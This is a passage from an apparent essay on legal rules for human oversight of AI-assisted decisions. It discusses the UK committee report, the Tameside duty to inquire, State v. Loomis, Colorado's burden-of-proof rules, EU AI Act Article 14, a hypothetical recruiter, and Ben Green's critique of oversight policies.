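Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the law on AI "patchy and confused". Its evidence included systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee also wrote that the presence of a human in the loop does not alone amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

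That would be hard to guarantee if reviewers see the output first, because of the anchoring described earlier. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her own judgement in the time she has, a condition the committee's wording leaves out. A well-informed officer may have an independent view but keep it to herself if she has to explain every override to a manager and never has to explain agreement.

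### The duty to inquire

The safeguards in Article 22C no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI still strongly affects the result. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule covers part of this gap for public authorities. (A different Huq argued against a right to a human decision.) The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester.

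The local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, a new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges who heard the case, asked whether the education secretary had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to keep the grammar schools, not whether its selection process was satisfactory. The education secretary also hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

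Both parts fit decisions made with an algorithm. An official can ask the wrong question by adopting whatever the model predicts, for example by treating a score for the chance of a child entering care as the answer to whether the child is in danger now. An official can also lack information that was easy to obtain, such as Mia's payslips. Samiul Huq adds that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquiring into the case. How much it has to find out depends on the powers it is using and how heavily it relies on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson gives councils similar advice in *AI in local decision making*, warning of trouble for an authority that can't explain where its inputs came from or how good they are.

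This duty is limited, however, because courts leave it mainly to the authority to decide how far to inquire. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Samiul Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because an authority that depends heavily on a system needs information about the system's reliability to make a rational decision.

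Huq may be right about a council that buys a risk score and never asks how often it is wrong. The harder case is a council that commissions one competent evaluation, learns that the score is accurate on average and stops inquiring. It would have a good defence in court, though its officials would have learned nothing from the evaluation about the particular family they were assessing. The duty also does not help applicants like Ana, because it binds public authorities and not private banks.

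### Loomis and the judge's own word

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a similar problem in sentencing. A judge had mentioned Eric Loomis's high risk scores from COMPAS before sending him to prison for six years. Loomis objected that he could not check a secret commercial formula, and that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence.

The court rejected the appeal. It held that a judge may consider the score, but the score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also include written warnings, for instance that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies suggest COMPAS may rate minority defendants as higher-risk too often. In the court's view, this is decision support because judges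 have the information and discretion to disagree with the score.

Under *Loomis*, much of the evidence that a judge decided independently comes from that same judge. The sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, because Loomis had been charged in connection with a drive-by shooting. But a judge's stated reasons can leave out what influenced the decision, as they apparently did in the war crimes experiment. The written warnings are also weak, because they urge caution about the score without specifying how much less weight a judge should give it.

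### Colorado puts the burden on the employer

Colorado starts from the opposite assumption. Its law on automated decision-making, SB26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), if a system ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a job candidate and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the result materially influenced the decision.

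One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the score was available to the manager, who can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

The evidence must show whether the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, and whether they had enough time, authority and expertise to conduct their own review. The employer can also offer evidence that it made a decision inconsistent with the output.

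A record of overrides shows that overriding is possible, but it needs careful interpretation. A good reviewer who works with a good system will mostly agree with it. An employer that wanted a better record could ask its recruiters to reject a few recommendations each month, which would satisfy a lawyer but make hiring worse.

An employer that can't rebut the presumption must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days and answer a request for more information within 15. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI may not assist in the review. This ban directly addresses anchoring, provided the reviewer also doesn't see the first recruiter's score.

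The presumption determines whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. An employer that proves it reviewed candidates carefully is therefore exempt from these duties, even if a misleading score influenced the recruiter. As under Article 22, the candidate may never learn of that influence.

The rules are not yet final, and a court hearing a challenge by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

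### The AI Act's rules for the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. These systems include many that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, and the requirement covers decision support as well as automation. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system.

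Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These are abilities, and a person can have an ability without using it. Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak protection, because people can know that a number shifts their estimates towards it and still give it too much weight. A company would do better to measure how often its reviewers catch errors planted in test cases, which would show whether oversight works. The article does not prescribe such a test.

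Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, says most global companies will have to comply by December 2027.

### A recruiter with thirty seconds per file

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job that is hard to define, such as managing a small team. Software ranks them, and a recruiter, Leila, chooses ten people to interview. She sees the ranking and spends 30 seconds on each file, or 100 minutes in all. She is free to choose anyone, but nine of her ten come from the software's top ten.

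| Rule | What it asks about Leila | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Did she weigh the files, or draw strongly on the ranking? | Probably an automated decision, if she usually follows the ranking this closely |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Was her involvement meaningful? | Doubtful; if not, the company may still automate but owes candidates the safeguards |
| Colorado's rules | Can the company prove an independent review with enough time? | Presumed influence, which 30 seconds will hardly rebut |
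| AI Act Article 14, once it applies | Could she understand, question and reverse the ranking? | Depends on the software, her training and her workload |

*Loomis* concerns sentencing and the duty to inquire concerns public authorities, so neither would help a candidate here. Even if Leila had to meet the *Loomis* standard, she might do so by giving reasons other than the ranking for each choice, and a skilled recruiter can always find such reasons in a CV.

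None of these rules sets a minimum review time, and adding one would be a mistake. For a nursing job where Leila only has to check for a valid licence, 30 seconds is plenty. For the management job, she would have to read what candidates did in earlier jobs and consider whether an unusual career fits. She would also need time to phone a candidate if she had a question about their file, as the loan officer needed time to ask Ana about the spring.

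The company could test how much Leila and her colleagues depend on the ranking by using old applications, so that nobody loses a job. Half of its recruiters would get the real ranking, and the other half would get one in which the top ten candidates have swapped places with ten from the middle. Suppose recruiters with the real ranking choose nine of the original top ten. If those with the altered ranking choose eight of the same people, they are judging the candidates for themselves. If they choose only one and fill the other places from the names now at the top, the ranking is determining their choices. This would be much better evidence than how often recruiters agree with the software, because they could agree with it equally often whether they judge for themselves or follow the ranking.

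Recruiters who passed might still choose badly. A recruiter who ignores the ranking and picks graduates of her own university exercises real independent judgement, and this would count as human involvement under all the rules in the table. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, have to address the quality of that judgement.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

All of these rules assume that a person can do the job if the law describes it well enough. Ben Green disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. Green argues that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies expect, citing the kind of evidence about automation bias and poor overrides described earlier. He also argues that the policies do harm because they legitimise flawed or controversial systems. An agency can answer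 criticism of an inaccurate risk score by saying that a human makes the final decision.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for that decision and produce evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval through a democratic process. This moves the burden of proof from the individual official to the agency and requires the proof before the algorithm can cause harm.

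Green considers only one possible role for people, correcting errors. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that a person may also justify a decision, answer for it, slow the process down or deal with the people affected. This variety of roles supports Green's demand for evidence, because an agency should say which role it has in mind and should not present someone as a check on errors if that person only explains decisions.

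Some human overseers also do better than Green's general claim suggests, such as the Allegheny County call screeners who received faulty scores and the best of the bail judges. Green could accept both examples, since his proposal would allow oversight where an agency can show that it works, but they count against any law that assumes oversight never works.

Institutions can fail in the same way as individuals, which is a more serious difficulty. Robodebt got past both the Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and another review before the launch would have helped only if the reviewers had received the legal advice about averaging. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) examines this wider setting. As Crick describes it, the competence, information, incentives and capacity of the organisation around the reviewer determine whether oversight is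 real or ceremonial.

Approval in advance also can't identify every exception. People at a public hearing on a lending model might have learned that it had no field for illness, if someone who had been ill spoke, but they could not have learned that Ana had recovered. An institution can require the bank to ask applicants about missed payments, check how often its officers correct wrong refusals, and withdraw the model if they can't, but someone, or some system, still has to read the letter Ana sends in reply.
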